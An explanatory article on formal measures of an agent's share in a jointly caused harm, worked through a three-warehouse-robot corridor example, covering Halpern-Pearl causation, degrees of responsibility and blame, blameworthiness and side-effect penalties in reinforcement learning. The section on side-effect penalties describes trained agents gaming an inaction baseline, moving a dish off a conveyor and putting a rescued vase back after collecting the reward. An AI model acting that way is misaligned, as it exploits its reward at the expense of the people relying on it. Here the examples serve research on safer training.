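# Degree of responsibility, Banzhaf and Shapley values as measures of an AI agent's share in a harm

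## Shared harm, causal models and side-effect penalties

A responsibility measure is a formula that gives each of several agents, whether people, firms, robots or software, a number for its part in a harm they caused together. One family of measures comes from computer scientists' work on causation. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) sets out the best-known of these, the degree of responsibility, which scores an act by how close it came to being decisive. A second family comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing what a group produces together. It includes the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, which both average how much an agent adds to groups of the others but weight those groups differently. People who build AI systems use both families, partly to work out who owes what after a harm and partly to train agents to cause less harm.

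### Three robots in a corridor

In a simple example, three warehouse robots, A, B and C, can each park in a corridor or drive on. A is wide, but when it parks it leaves a gap that a person can walk through. Either of the smaller robots, B or C, can close that gap, but without A the two of them leave plenty of room. The corridor is therefore blocked only when A and at least one of B and C park. Suppose all three park and cause 12 units of harm, such as minutes of somebody's working time. What is A's share of the 12?

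This toy case is similar to one that researchers already simulate. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) studies warehouse robots that are harmless individually but shut human workers out when several of them carry large shelves through the same narrow corridor. In its simulations, the harm grows with the logarithm of the number of robots, so an eleventh robot adds little to the harm done by ten. In the case of A, B and C, the harm instead happens either in full or not at all, and the robots have unequal parts in it.

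Any answer needs a way to work out what would have happened otherwise, and a causal model supplies one. It consists of variables, plus equations that fix how each variable's value follows from the others. Here A, B and C are variables with the value 1 if the robot parks and 0 if it drives on, and two equations do the rest:

Blocked = min(A, max(B, C))

Harm = 12 × Blocked

The max means that either small robot is enough, and the min means that A has to be there too. Halpern uses the same two functions for a forest fire, with max if either lightning or an arsonist's match is enough to start it and min if the wood is so wet that it takes both. The equations run only one way, like assignments in a computer program, so if a falling rack blocks the corridor instead, we can't infer from this where A is.

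An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting A to 0 gives min(0, max(1, 1)) = 0, so there is no blockage and no harm. Setting B to 0 instead gives min(1, max(0, 1)) = 1, so the corridor stays shut and the harm stays at 12. Setting only C to 0 has the same result as setting only B to 0.

This is the but-for test, which according to Halpern is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law. An act is a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it, with everything else left as it was. A's parking passes this test, but B's and C's do not, even though setting both to 0 would open the corridor and prevent the harm. B and C overdetermine the blockage because more robots parked than the harm required, so neither B nor C was decisive.

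The problem gets worse in larger groups. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen by a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. All 100 overfish. If any one of them had not, the other 99 would still have wiped out the fish, so no single fisherman is a but-for cause of the outcome, even though the fishermen alone brought it about. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause avoids this problem by applying the but-for test under hypothetical changes to the other variables.

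The but-for test can also overcount harm. If only A and B had parked, each would be a but-for cause of all 12 units, and their effects would add up to 24. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a language-model agent's run as a causal model and re-executes it with single steps changed. It describes the same pattern when a failure needs two bad steps, because testing each one while the other stays bad makes both look fully responsible.

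Interactions between causes were fairly common in one simulation of payment agents. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, simulated agents that lose money when messages between financial systems arrive late or go missing. In 27.8% of the episodes with such losses, the effects of repairing the faults one at a time did not add up to the effect of repairing them all. In 5.6%, no single repair made any difference, although repairing everything did. These rates belong to that simulator and would be different elsewhere.

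Sharma's simulations also show that no causal model can identify a cause it has no variable for. A version with variables for the agent's actions but none for the messages charged the agent a total of $114,383.40 for every episode in which messages were at fault. The three-robot model likewise has no variable for a dispatcher who sent three robots to one corridor, so any measure based on it will divide the 12 units among the robots, whatever the dispatcher did.

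### The same case as a table

Game theorists would instead describe the afternoon by assigning a number, called its worth, to every group of agents, or coalition. For harm, the worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the harm that results when the agents in S keep their actual acts and all the others switch to a stated alternative, which here is driving on.

| Robots that still park (S) | Robots that drive on | v(S), in units of harm |
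|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | 0 |
| A | B, C | 0 |
| B | A, C | 0 |
| C | A, B | 0 |
| A, B | C | 12 |
| A, C | B | 12 |
| B, C | A | 0 |
| A, B, C | none | 12 |

Each row is one intervention on the causal model, so anyone with the equations can fill in the table. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of trained agents, uses the same construction, with agents inside the coalition following their learned policies and the rest following a baseline policy. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two vehicles at a snowy junction and instead let the agents outside the coalition do whatever makes a crash least likely. The empty coalition then has a worth of 0.12, because even when both vehicles brake, there is a 0.2 × 0.6 chance that neither stops. In the corridor, no such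 risk of harm remains.

The but-for test uses only the last four rows. It compares the total of 12 units when all three agents are present with the total when one is removed, which is 0 without A and 12 without either B or C. The earlier rows are needed to see that B adds 12 units when only A is in the corridor, but none when A and C are both there.

Reducing the causal model to the table loses some information. Suppose B rolled in first and closed the gap, and C arrived a minute later, when the corridor was already shut. The eight numbers in the table would not change. A causal model can include a variable for which robot closed the gap, which makes it possible to treat B and C differently. Halpern adds variables for whose rock hit in a similar example, where two people throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock shatters it, but the second would have done so otherwise.

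### Penalties for side effects

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and it has no reason to care about anything the reward leaves out. If the reward is only for crossing a room quickly, the agent will walk through a vase that stands on the shortest path. A side-effect penalty is a term that the designer subtracts from the agent's reward for unwanted changes to its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total as

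r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, d measures how far the next state lies from some baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β the penalty outweighs the moment saved by going through the vase. It does not outweigh the reward for making an omelette, which nobody can do without breaking eggs.

The starting state is a workable baseline as long as the agent is the only source of change, but it goes wrong when someone else is also acting. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so a penalty measured from the starting state counts the customer's meal against the agent. The trained agent therefore moves the dish off the belt, although it could have reached its goal in just as many steps without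 touching it.

A designer who trains an agent in a shared environment has to decide which changes to attribute to the agent. This is easy in the restaurant, where the customer would have eaten anyway, but not in the corridor. Giving every robot the full penalty of 12 would impose 36 units of penalty for 12 units of harm, and would penalize C for a blockage that C alone could not have prevented. Giving each robot a third would ignore that only A could have cleared the corridor by itself. In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's system, a central monitor calculates the joint penalty and divides it among the robots according to how far each could have lowered it. Each robot then plans on its own.

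### A verdict and a training penalty

A number for A's share can serve two purposes. One is to help an insurer or an engineer judge afterwards who caused the harm. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) treats this kind of attribution as backward-looking, starting from a fixed history. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) state in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that their aim is to evaluate each agent's contribution to a bad result, not to help the agents learn.

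The debugging of language-model agents works this way too. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the decisive agent and step in a failed run, by asking how the run would have unfolded had the agent acted correctly at that step. Several steps may pass this test, and by convention the earliest one counts. If only A and B had parked, this convention would pick whichever of them parked first and assign no responsibility to the other. That is fine for choosing where to start debugging, but it is a poor way to divide the cost of a harm. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) finds that such failures often admit several plausible attributions, and that benchmarks with one right answer have understated how well language models do the task.

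The other purpose is a training penalty, for which the afternoon matters only because the robots learn from it. The number goes into their rewards and changes how they act, which affects the state of the corridor next week. A mistaken verdict wrongs an agent once, but a mistaken penalty acts on the agent throughout training, and the agent adapts to it, as the one in the sushi restaurant did. If somebody has to pay for the 12 units, the shares in a verdict should add up to 12. Penalties don't have to add up to the total, so a designer could penalize A and B by 12 each if that made the robots behave.

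The two purposes are still connected, because a designer can build a penalty out of expected verdicts. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) distinguishes the harm an act caused from the harm to expect before taking it, and calculates expected harm by averaging the harm caused over the possible outcomes. In its example, a disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so survival is the same. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with 0 for treatment 1. An agent that maximises survival alone is indifferent between the two, while one that also subtracts a penalty proportional to expected harm chooses treatment 1.

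### Compared with what?

All of these calculations compare what an agent did with an alternative action, which someone has to specify. Richens and colleagues include a default action in their definition of harm. The default might be a placebo when judging a medicine, or standard clinical practice when judging a negligent medical decision. Side-effect penalties often take inaction as the default, which is a poor fit for a corridor because a robot that stands still there can block it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) makes the general point that inaction is not always a safe policy.

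Using inaction as the baseline also causes trouble over time. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and to run both branches forward so that delayed effects still count.

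The choice of alternative can even reverse the sign of the answer. If A's only other stopping place was in front of a loading dock, where it would have caused 20 units of delay, parking in the corridor reduced the delay by 8 units. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a second benchmark, a default level of well-being that an outcome must fall below to count as harm. If the accepted default in a warehouse were a delay of 15 units, a delay of 12 would not count as harm.

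A, B and C could each drive on instead, which would disadvantage no one. This alternative determines every number in the table, but it doesn't settle A's share of the harm. The degree of responsibility, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the difference penalty give four different answers for the same three robots. The difference penalty is the actual harm minus the harm that would have occurred if the agent being assessed had alone taken a default action.

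## Degree of responsibility as distance from being decisive

The but-for test counts only A's parking as a cause of the blockage. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) starts from the same test but counts how many other things would have had to change for an act to pass it. An act that passes as things stand has a degree of responsibility of 1. If one other thing has to change first, the degree is 1/2, if two do, it is 1/3, and so on.

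The main example is a vote. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference, because one switch still leaves a 10–1 win. But five switches would make the result 6–5, and then any remaining vote for the winner would be decisive. Each voter's degree is therefore 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. After a 1001–0 win, it would be 1/501. The 100 fishermen who wiped out their fish when 10 would have been enough have a degree of 1/91 each, because 90 others would have to stop fishing before one more fisherman could save the fish by stopping too.

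The degree of responsibility fits how people talk about voting better than a yes-or-no notion of causation, under which either nobody caused the 11–0 win or every voter caused it as much as each majority voter caused the 6–5 win. It assigns full responsibility wherever the but-for test finds a cause, and lesser degrees to causes that the test misses. It can also be calculated from the causal model alone, without knowing how likely each robot was to park.

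Chockler and Halpern propose the degree of responsibility as a measure of fault tolerance. A component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure, while a degree of 1/3 means that the system can survive two simultaneous failures. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, describes a similar use in checking hardware and software designs. Suppose every request to a system must eventually receive a grant, and one request receives three. A check that deletes one grant at a time would find that none of them matters, because the other two still satisfy the requirement. Each grant has a degree of 1/3, which shows an engineer that all three play a part and that any two could be removed.

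Some evidence also suggests that people judge responsibility roughly this way. Halpern cites Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) for this, although their later work with Zultan suggests that people also consider how many different ways an act could have become decisive.

### What counts as a cause

An act needs to be an actual cause to have any degree of responsibility at all. Chockler and Halpern take their definition of a cause from Halpern and Pearl's paper of 2001. An act X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and situation, if it meets three conditions:

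1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome depends on the act under some contingency. More exactly, there is a way to divide the model's variables into a set Z, which contains X, and a set W, and to choose values w′ for the variables in W, so that (a) with W at w′, giving X some other value prevents the outcome, and (b) with W at w′ and X at its actual value, the outcome still happens, even after restoring any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
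3. The cause is minimal, which means that no smaller part of it meets condition 2.

The minimality condition stops "parked and flashed its lights" from counting as a cause when parking alone would do. Part (a) of condition 2 is the but-for test, applied after a hypothetical change to something else. Part (b) limits which changes are allowed. They may remove whatever was masking the act's effect, but the act must still be enough to bring about the outcome.

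The degree of responsibility is 0 for an act that is not a cause. For a cause it is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of variables in W that have to take values other than their actual ones.

In the corridor, A passes part (a) without any change to the others, so k = 0 and its degree is 1. To test B, we put C in W and set it to 0. The outcome then depends on B, because min(1, max(1, 0)) = 1 if B parks and min(1, max(0, 0)) = 0 if it drives on. This required one change, so k = 1 and B's degree is 1/2. By the same reasoning, C's degree is also 1/2.

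Multiplying these degrees by the 12 units of harm gives 12 for A and 6 each for B and C, or 24 units in all. This multiplication is an extra step, since Chockler and Halpern define the degree for an event that either happens or doesn't. Under their definition, the degrees also don't have to add up to 1. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 election and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election.

### Two rocks and a bottle

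Part (b) of condition 2 matters when one cause produces the effect before another can. In the earlier example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first and shatters it. In a model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering, Suzy and Billy are in the same position as B and C, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. That seems wrong, because Billy's rock never touched the bottle.

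Chockler and Halpern add two variables, one for whether Suzy's rock hits and one for whether Billy's does. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's has not already hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

To test whether Billy's throw is a cause, suppose Suzy doesn't throw. The bottle then shatters only if Billy throws, so his throw passes part (a). But part (b) requires the bottle to shatter even when "Billy's rock hits" is restored to its actual value of 0. With no throw from Suzy and no hit from Billy, the bottle stays whole. No other contingency works, so Billy's throw is not a cause and his degree of responsibility is 0.

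Suzy's throw is a cause, but her degree depends on which contingencies the modeller allows. If Billy's variables keep their actual values, he throws but his rock doesn't hit, so the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw. Nothing in W has changed, so k = 0 and her degree is 1. But this contingency is physically impossible, because a perfectly aimed rock would miss an intact bottle. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller bar such settings. The nearest remaining contingency is that Billy doesn't throw, which is one change, so Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. They seem to prefer this answer, since they give it in their introduction.

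The same reasoning applies if B closed the gap in the corridor and C rolled up a minute later. If the model includes a variable for which robot closed the gap, A still has 12 units and B has 12 or 6, depending on whether impossible contingencies count. C drops from 6 units to 0 because it was late, although it parked in the same place and would have blocked the corridor if B hadn't. Chockler and Halpern admit that a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible.

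### The modeller's choices

The model that gives Billy 1/2 and the one that gives him 0 describe the same story of the two rocks, but the second has more variables. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as a strength, because it moves the argument to which model describes the world better, which people already argue about in court. For example, a prosecutor can point to the side on which the bullet entered to show which of two gunmen killed the victim. That fact plays the same part as the variable for whether Billy's rock hits.

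Still, adding variables doesn't always settle whether an event is a cause. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) constructs an infinite series of models, each extending the last without contradicting it, in which the same event alternates between being a cause and not being one. These models are artificial, and a real investigation would stop after a few variables, but they show that more detail isn't guaranteed to lead to a stable verdict.

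An agent's degree of responsibility also depends on which values the modeller allows each variable to take, including the variables for other agents. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives an example in which a large company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and a small one dumps 60, when 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. If the large company could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, the small one is not a cause under the original definition, because the fish die if the large company dumps and survive if it doesn't, whatever the small one does. But if the large company could also have dumped 50 kilograms, the small one's 60 would have been decisive in that case, and its degree of responsibility rises from 0 to 1/2.

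Two situations can have the same equations but call for different answers. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the gap closes if B parks or C parks. The bodyguard therefore gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the victim's survival, even though nobody had poisoned the coffee.

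To fix this, Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and ignores any contingency that isn't at least as normal as what actually happened. Poisoning coffee is abnormal, so this excludes the contingency that made the bodyguard matter. In a warehouse where robots are supposed to keep the corridor clear, it would be normal for C to drive on, so B's degree of responsibility would stay at 1/2. Halpern concedes that such a ranking gives the modeller another way to deny any causal claim, and suggests basing it on things other people can check, such as how often something happens, moral rules and agreed conventions.

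### The 2015 definition

Halpern's 2015 paper restricts contingencies much more, allowing them only to freeze variables outside the proposed cause at their actual values. This makes part (b) of condition 2 unnecessary, because a contingency that changes nothing can't have side effects. Suzy's throw is still a cause, since freezing Billy's miss is enough to show it, but the bodyguard's antidote no longer counts as a cause by itself.

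The restriction removes some strange results, including one that Halpern takes from Livengood. In a two-candidate election that ends 17–2, the two people who voted for the loser are not causes of the winner's victory. Under the older definitions, they become causes if a third candidate stands, even one who gets no votes. If eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, the count would have been 9–2–8, and one of the loser's supporters could then have forced a tie by switching to the third candidate too. The 1/(k + 1) formula would give that person a degree of responsibility of 1/9 for a victory they voted against, compared with 1/8 for someone who voted for the winner. Under the 2015 definition, the loser's supporters are not causes.

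Here, neither B's parking nor C's is a cause alone, because freezing either robot where it parked leaves the corridor blocked whatever the other does. Together they form one cause, because moving both robots would have cleared the corridor. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a matching formula, 1/k, where k is the smallest possible total of the variables in the cause and those the contingency freezes. A gets 1, and B and C get 1/2 each, as before. In the 11–0 election any six voters form a cause, so each voter still gets 1/6. If a plan needs n tasks and nobody does any of them, each omission gets 1/n.

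*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) applies a similar rule to software-controlled machines. It divides 1 by the size of a minimal set of causes and estimates the result by sampling.

The two formulas don't always agree. The 2004 formula counts only variables that change, while the later one also counts variables that are frozen. Suzy's degree under the later formula is 1/2 even if physically impossible contingencies are allowed, because showing that her throw mattered requires changing the throw and freezing one other variable.

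### Limits that Chockler and Halpern concede

Chockler and Halpern write that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. By design it leaves out intentions. It also leaves out what the agent knew, which they handle separately through the degree of blame. It gives a degree of 1 both to the only voter in an election won 1–0 and to each of the hundred winning voters in one won 100–99. A likewise has a degree of 1 whether it needed one smaller robot or fifty to block the corridor.

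The size of a contribution doesn't count either. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each variable a weight and defining the degree as

weight of the act / (weight of the act + weight of the changes needed)

This works if either load would have been enough on its own. On a porch that could bear only 50 pounds, the degrees would be 900/1000 = 0.9 and 100/1000 = 0.1. But it doesn't help with the paper's own example, where the limit is 999 pounds. Each load was already decisive there, with no other change needed, so both people get 1 however the modeller weights them. The paper gives them both 1/2, which looks like a slip.

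Halpern mentions other possible adjustments, such as halving the degree with each further change, so that it becomes 1/2^k, or counting the ways an act could have become decisive. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another 3, and both may split them. If both back the winner, the standard formula gives the smaller voter 1/2, and would do so even if that voter had one vote and the other had 1,000. Counting ways gives the smaller voter 3/8, because three of the eight possible changes to the larger voter's split would have made the smaller voter's votes decisive. Halpern leaves open which version suits which use.

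Dividing damages by degree of responsibility also conflicts with American tort law. As Chockler and Halpern point out, a standard principle there is that a wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because somebody else also caused the injury. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either was enough to break it, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which suggests that each should pay $50. But if Billy can't pay, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

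### When agents act more than once

In the corridor case, each robot acts once. Most agents act many times, and their later actions depend on what happened earlier. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extend the measure to such cases. The process in their title is a standard model of several agents that each see part of a changing situation and act step by step. To make it a causal model, they write every chance event as a separate variable, so that chance events can turn out the same way in a hypothetical run as in the real one. They also add a variable for each agent's information state, which is whatever the agent bases its next action on.

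One of their examples is an assassin who has two opportunities to poison a victim's water, and whose policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at step 1 and does nothing at step 2, and the victim dies. Without the poison at step 1, the assassin would have added it at step 2, so the act at step 1 fails the but-for test. It is a cause only if we hold fixed that the assassin did nothing at step 2. The cause and the contingency contain one action each, so the assassin's degree is 1/2. If the policy had been to poison the water at step 1 and never again, the degree would have been 1. The more determined assassin therefore gets half as much responsibility for the same actions and the same result.

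The degree halves because Alechina and colleagues count frozen variables as changes. Under the 2004 formula, the assassin's inaction at step 2 is not a change, so k = 0 and the degree is 1 under both policies. The objection applies only to the later version of the measure. Under that version, A could cut its 12 units to 6 by adopting a policy of coming back to park a minute later whenever it had driven on.

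Triantafyllou and colleagues also take up an objection from *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021). An agent's degree of responsibility depends only on the cause that gives it the highest score, not on how many causes the agent takes part in. An agent that could have prevented the harm in a dozen ways may therefore get the same degree as one that could have prevented it in only one way, although the first had more power over the outcome.

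Their repaired formula averages over all the causes:

degree = Σ b_c · (m_c / k_c) / Σ b_c

Here c runs over every combination of a cause, the alternative actions that would have prevented the outcome, and the contingency. The designer chooses the weight b_c, and m_c is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause. k_c is the number of actions in the cause and the contingency, excluding the agent's own actions in the contingency. This exclusion removes the assassin's discount. The inaction at step 2 no longer counts, so k_c = 1 and the degree is 1 under both policies.

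The corridor case has two causes, A's parking and the joint parking of B and C. With equal weights, A's degree is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and B's and C's are (0 + 1/2)/2 = 1/4 each. That makes 6, 3 and 3 units, which add up to 12 here because no contingency is involved. The drawback of averaging is that A's degree falls from 1 to 1/2 because B and C together could also have cleared the corridor, even though A could have cleared it alone.

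Triantafyllou and colleagues also change the definition of a cause. In another of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who is watching poisons the wine instead. Under the 2015 definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death because, with the poison held fixed in the wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. The bodyguard would get a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But the bodyguard could not have saved the victim, since the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote.

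The new definition starts from a minimal set of actions that, if changed, would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set belongs to the cause if the agent who took it would have been in the same information state in the hypothetical run. Otherwise, it belongs to the contingency. The assassin's action alone forms such a set, so the bodyguard is not a cause.

### A test with a card game

To find out how much these differences matter, Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. Each player holds cards numbered 1 to N. In every round a prize card is turned up, each player plays a card, and the highest bid wins the value of the prize. In their version, two agents that follow simple fixed rules play as a team against two opponents, and the team with the higher combined bid takes the prize. The researchers examined only games that the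 agents failed to win, 50 for each N from 4 to 8, and searched for different card choices that would have won them.

Even a five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw had 19 combinations of cause, alternative actions and contingency. Applied to the published list of these combinations, the older formula gives a degree of responsibility of 1 for one agent, who could have won the game by changing only the opening card, and 1/2 for its teammate. The repaired formula with equal weights gives about 0.32 for the first agent and 0.61 for the teammate. The teammate now ranks higher because it had more ways of turning the draw into a win, and because its own later cards no longer reduce its degree.

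With N = 6, the two agents take 12 actions. In most of these games, at least two of these actions counted as parts of causes under the 2015 definition, and at least three under the plain but-for test, even though the agent's information state would have been different in the hypothetical run. Most games had 13 or more causes under the 2015 definition, and at least four of those causes relied on more actions than necessary.

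Correcting these errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by at most 50% to 112% in any game, depending on the formula. Each figure is the sum of the changes for both agents, so the highest possible figure is 200%. The older formula was the most sensitive to the correction for information states, but removing the causes that relied on unnecessary actions changed its results in only one of the 250 games.

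The researchers could make these corrections because they knew both agents' policies and every chance event in the game. An investigator with only a log of what three robots did would have to guess what each would have done otherwise. Whether the assassin's degree of responsibility was 1/2 or 1 depended on this kind of counterfactual.

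## Blame and blameworthiness as judgments about what an agent knew

If C's sensors had failed and it mistook the corridor for an empty storage bay, its degree of responsibility would still be 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame allows for such mistakes. It is the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected before acting:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) · dr(s)

Here s runs over the situations the agent considered possible, Pr(s) is the probability it gave to each, and dr(s) is the degree of responsibility its act would have in that situation. The situations can differ in their facts, such as where the other robots are, or in their causal laws, such as how wide a gap a person needs.

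Chockler and Halpern's example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle contains live bullets and the other nine contain blanks, but the marksmen don't know who has which. They all shoot, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each thought there was a 1/10 chance of having the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who had the live bullets but was certain of having blanks would have a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0, and these values would be reversed for one who had blanks but was certain of having live bullets.

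Suppose each robot in the corridor thought that each of the others had an even chance of parking, independently. From B's point of view, there was a 1/4 chance that A and C would both park, giving B a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and a 1/4 chance that only A would park, giving B a degree of 1. If A drove on, the corridor would stay open and B's degree would be 0. B's degree of blame is therefore 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/8, and so is C's. A's is 3/4, the chance that at least one of the smaller robots would park. Multiplying these by the 12 units of harm gives 9 for A and 4.5 each for B and C.

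### Which beliefs count

The formula works with any set of beliefs, so someone has to choose which to use. Chockler and Halpern describe three options: what the agent believed before acting, what it should have believed then, and what it believes afterwards. They note that different legal theories have treated each of the three as relevant, citing Hart and Honoré's work on causation in the law.

Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, and the patient dies because the drug is dangerous for people with that condition. If the doctor did not know of the danger, the degree of blame is 0 relative to the doctor's own beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented, and that the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to the beliefs the doctor would then have had. It also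 rises if we use the doctor's beliefs after the death, because the death is evidence that the drug was harmful.

The degree of blame can depend heavily on when it is judged. Suppose Joe sprays insecticide on a cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300. Before anyone falls ill, there is a 10% chance that the spraying will give Glenn a cold he would otherwise have avoided, so Joe's degree of blame is 0.1, or $30. Once Glenn has a cold, there is a 1/3 chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3, or $100. The two amounts are consistent, because paying $100 in 30% of cases costs $30 on average. Joe needs the $30 figure to decide whether to spray, while a court that hears the case after Glenn falls ill needs the $100 figure.

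*What an agent should have believed* is the hardest of the three to settle, because it requires a standard that the formula doesn't provide. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a drunk driver who sincerely thinks an accident is unlikely. If we judged blame by the driver's own beliefs, being drunk would be an excuse.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that a causal contribution to a harm isn't enough to make a party responsible, because responsibility also depends on what the party knew, or should reasonably have known, beforehand. If C parked because its map showed the corridor as twice its real width, its degree of blame might be 0, given what it believed. An operator who had ignored a notice to update the map would be a better candidate for blame.

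### Blameworthiness and the cost of acting otherwise

The degree of blame ignores what it would have cost the agent to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include this cost, and replace the degree of responsibility with a simpler quantity: how much less likely the agent believed the harm would have been if it had done something else. They write this difference as

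δ = max(0, Pr(harm if a) − Pr(harm if a′))

where a is what the agent did and a′ is an alternative. The blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is then

δ · (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

where c is the expected cost of each act to the agent. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and it sets how much costs matter. A large N makes them almost irrelevant, while an N only just above the cost of the alternative can excuse the agent almost entirely. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

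Suppose Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own, and did nothing. The difference δ is 1, the highest possible, but few people would blame Bob. If N is only slightly larger than the cost of dying, his blameworthiness is close to 0.

Suppose the robots again think that each of the others has an even chance of parking, and that driving on costs a robot 2 units more than parking, with N = 10. A expects a 3/4 chance of a blockage if it parks and 0 if it drives on, so its blameworthiness is 3/4 × 8/10 = 0.6. B expects a 1/2 chance if it parks, because a blockage then occurs if A parks too. If B drives on, the chance is still 1/4, because A and C may both park. B's blameworthiness is therefore 1/4 × 8/10 = 0.2, and so is C's.

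Even if driving on cost nothing extra, B's blameworthiness would be only 1/4, compared with a degree of blame of 3/8. The gap comes from the case in which all three park, where B's act is half responsible under the degree of blame but makes no difference under blameworthiness.

Blameworthiness always concerns a particular outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who can pull a lever when six people are in danger. Five will die either way, but pulling the lever cuts the sixth person's risk of death from 1 to 0.2. Someone who doesn't pull it has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling it has no drawbacks, 0.8 for the sixth.

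It also leaves out intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. A robot that parks to save its battery would have parked whether or not this blocked anyone, so it did not intend the blockage. Side effects in general are unintended in this sense, but an agent can still be highly blameworthy for them.

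Finally, blameworthiness doesn't depend on whether the harm happened. A robot that parks when it expects a 3/4 chance of a blockage is just as blameworthy even if the others drive on and nobody is delayed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite experiments by Cushman (2008) in which people's judgments of how wrong an act was depended largely on the agent's state of mind, while their judgments about punishment also depended on what the act had caused. Blameworthiness fits the judgments of wrongness better than those about punishment. An agent can also calculate its blameworthiness before it acts.

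### A hundred fishermen, each almost blameless

Measuring blame by the difference one agent could have made is a problem in large groups, where that difference may be close to nothing. Each of the 100 fishermen expected at least ten others to overfish, which was enough to wipe out the fish, so each could reasonably think that stopping would change nothing. Friedenberg and Halpern point out that this makes every fisherman's blameworthiness almost 0, although the group is clearly to blame. We can't dismiss the fishermen's beliefs as unreasonable, because they turned out to be correct.

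This can happen even when the fishermen aren't very sure what the others will do. One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfish. If each fisherman thought each of the others had a 50% chance of overfishing, the chance of this would be about 3 in a billion billion. With a 10% chance instead, it would be about 13%, and the 100 fishermen's blameworthiness would add up to about 13 for a single outcome. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much the group is to blame.

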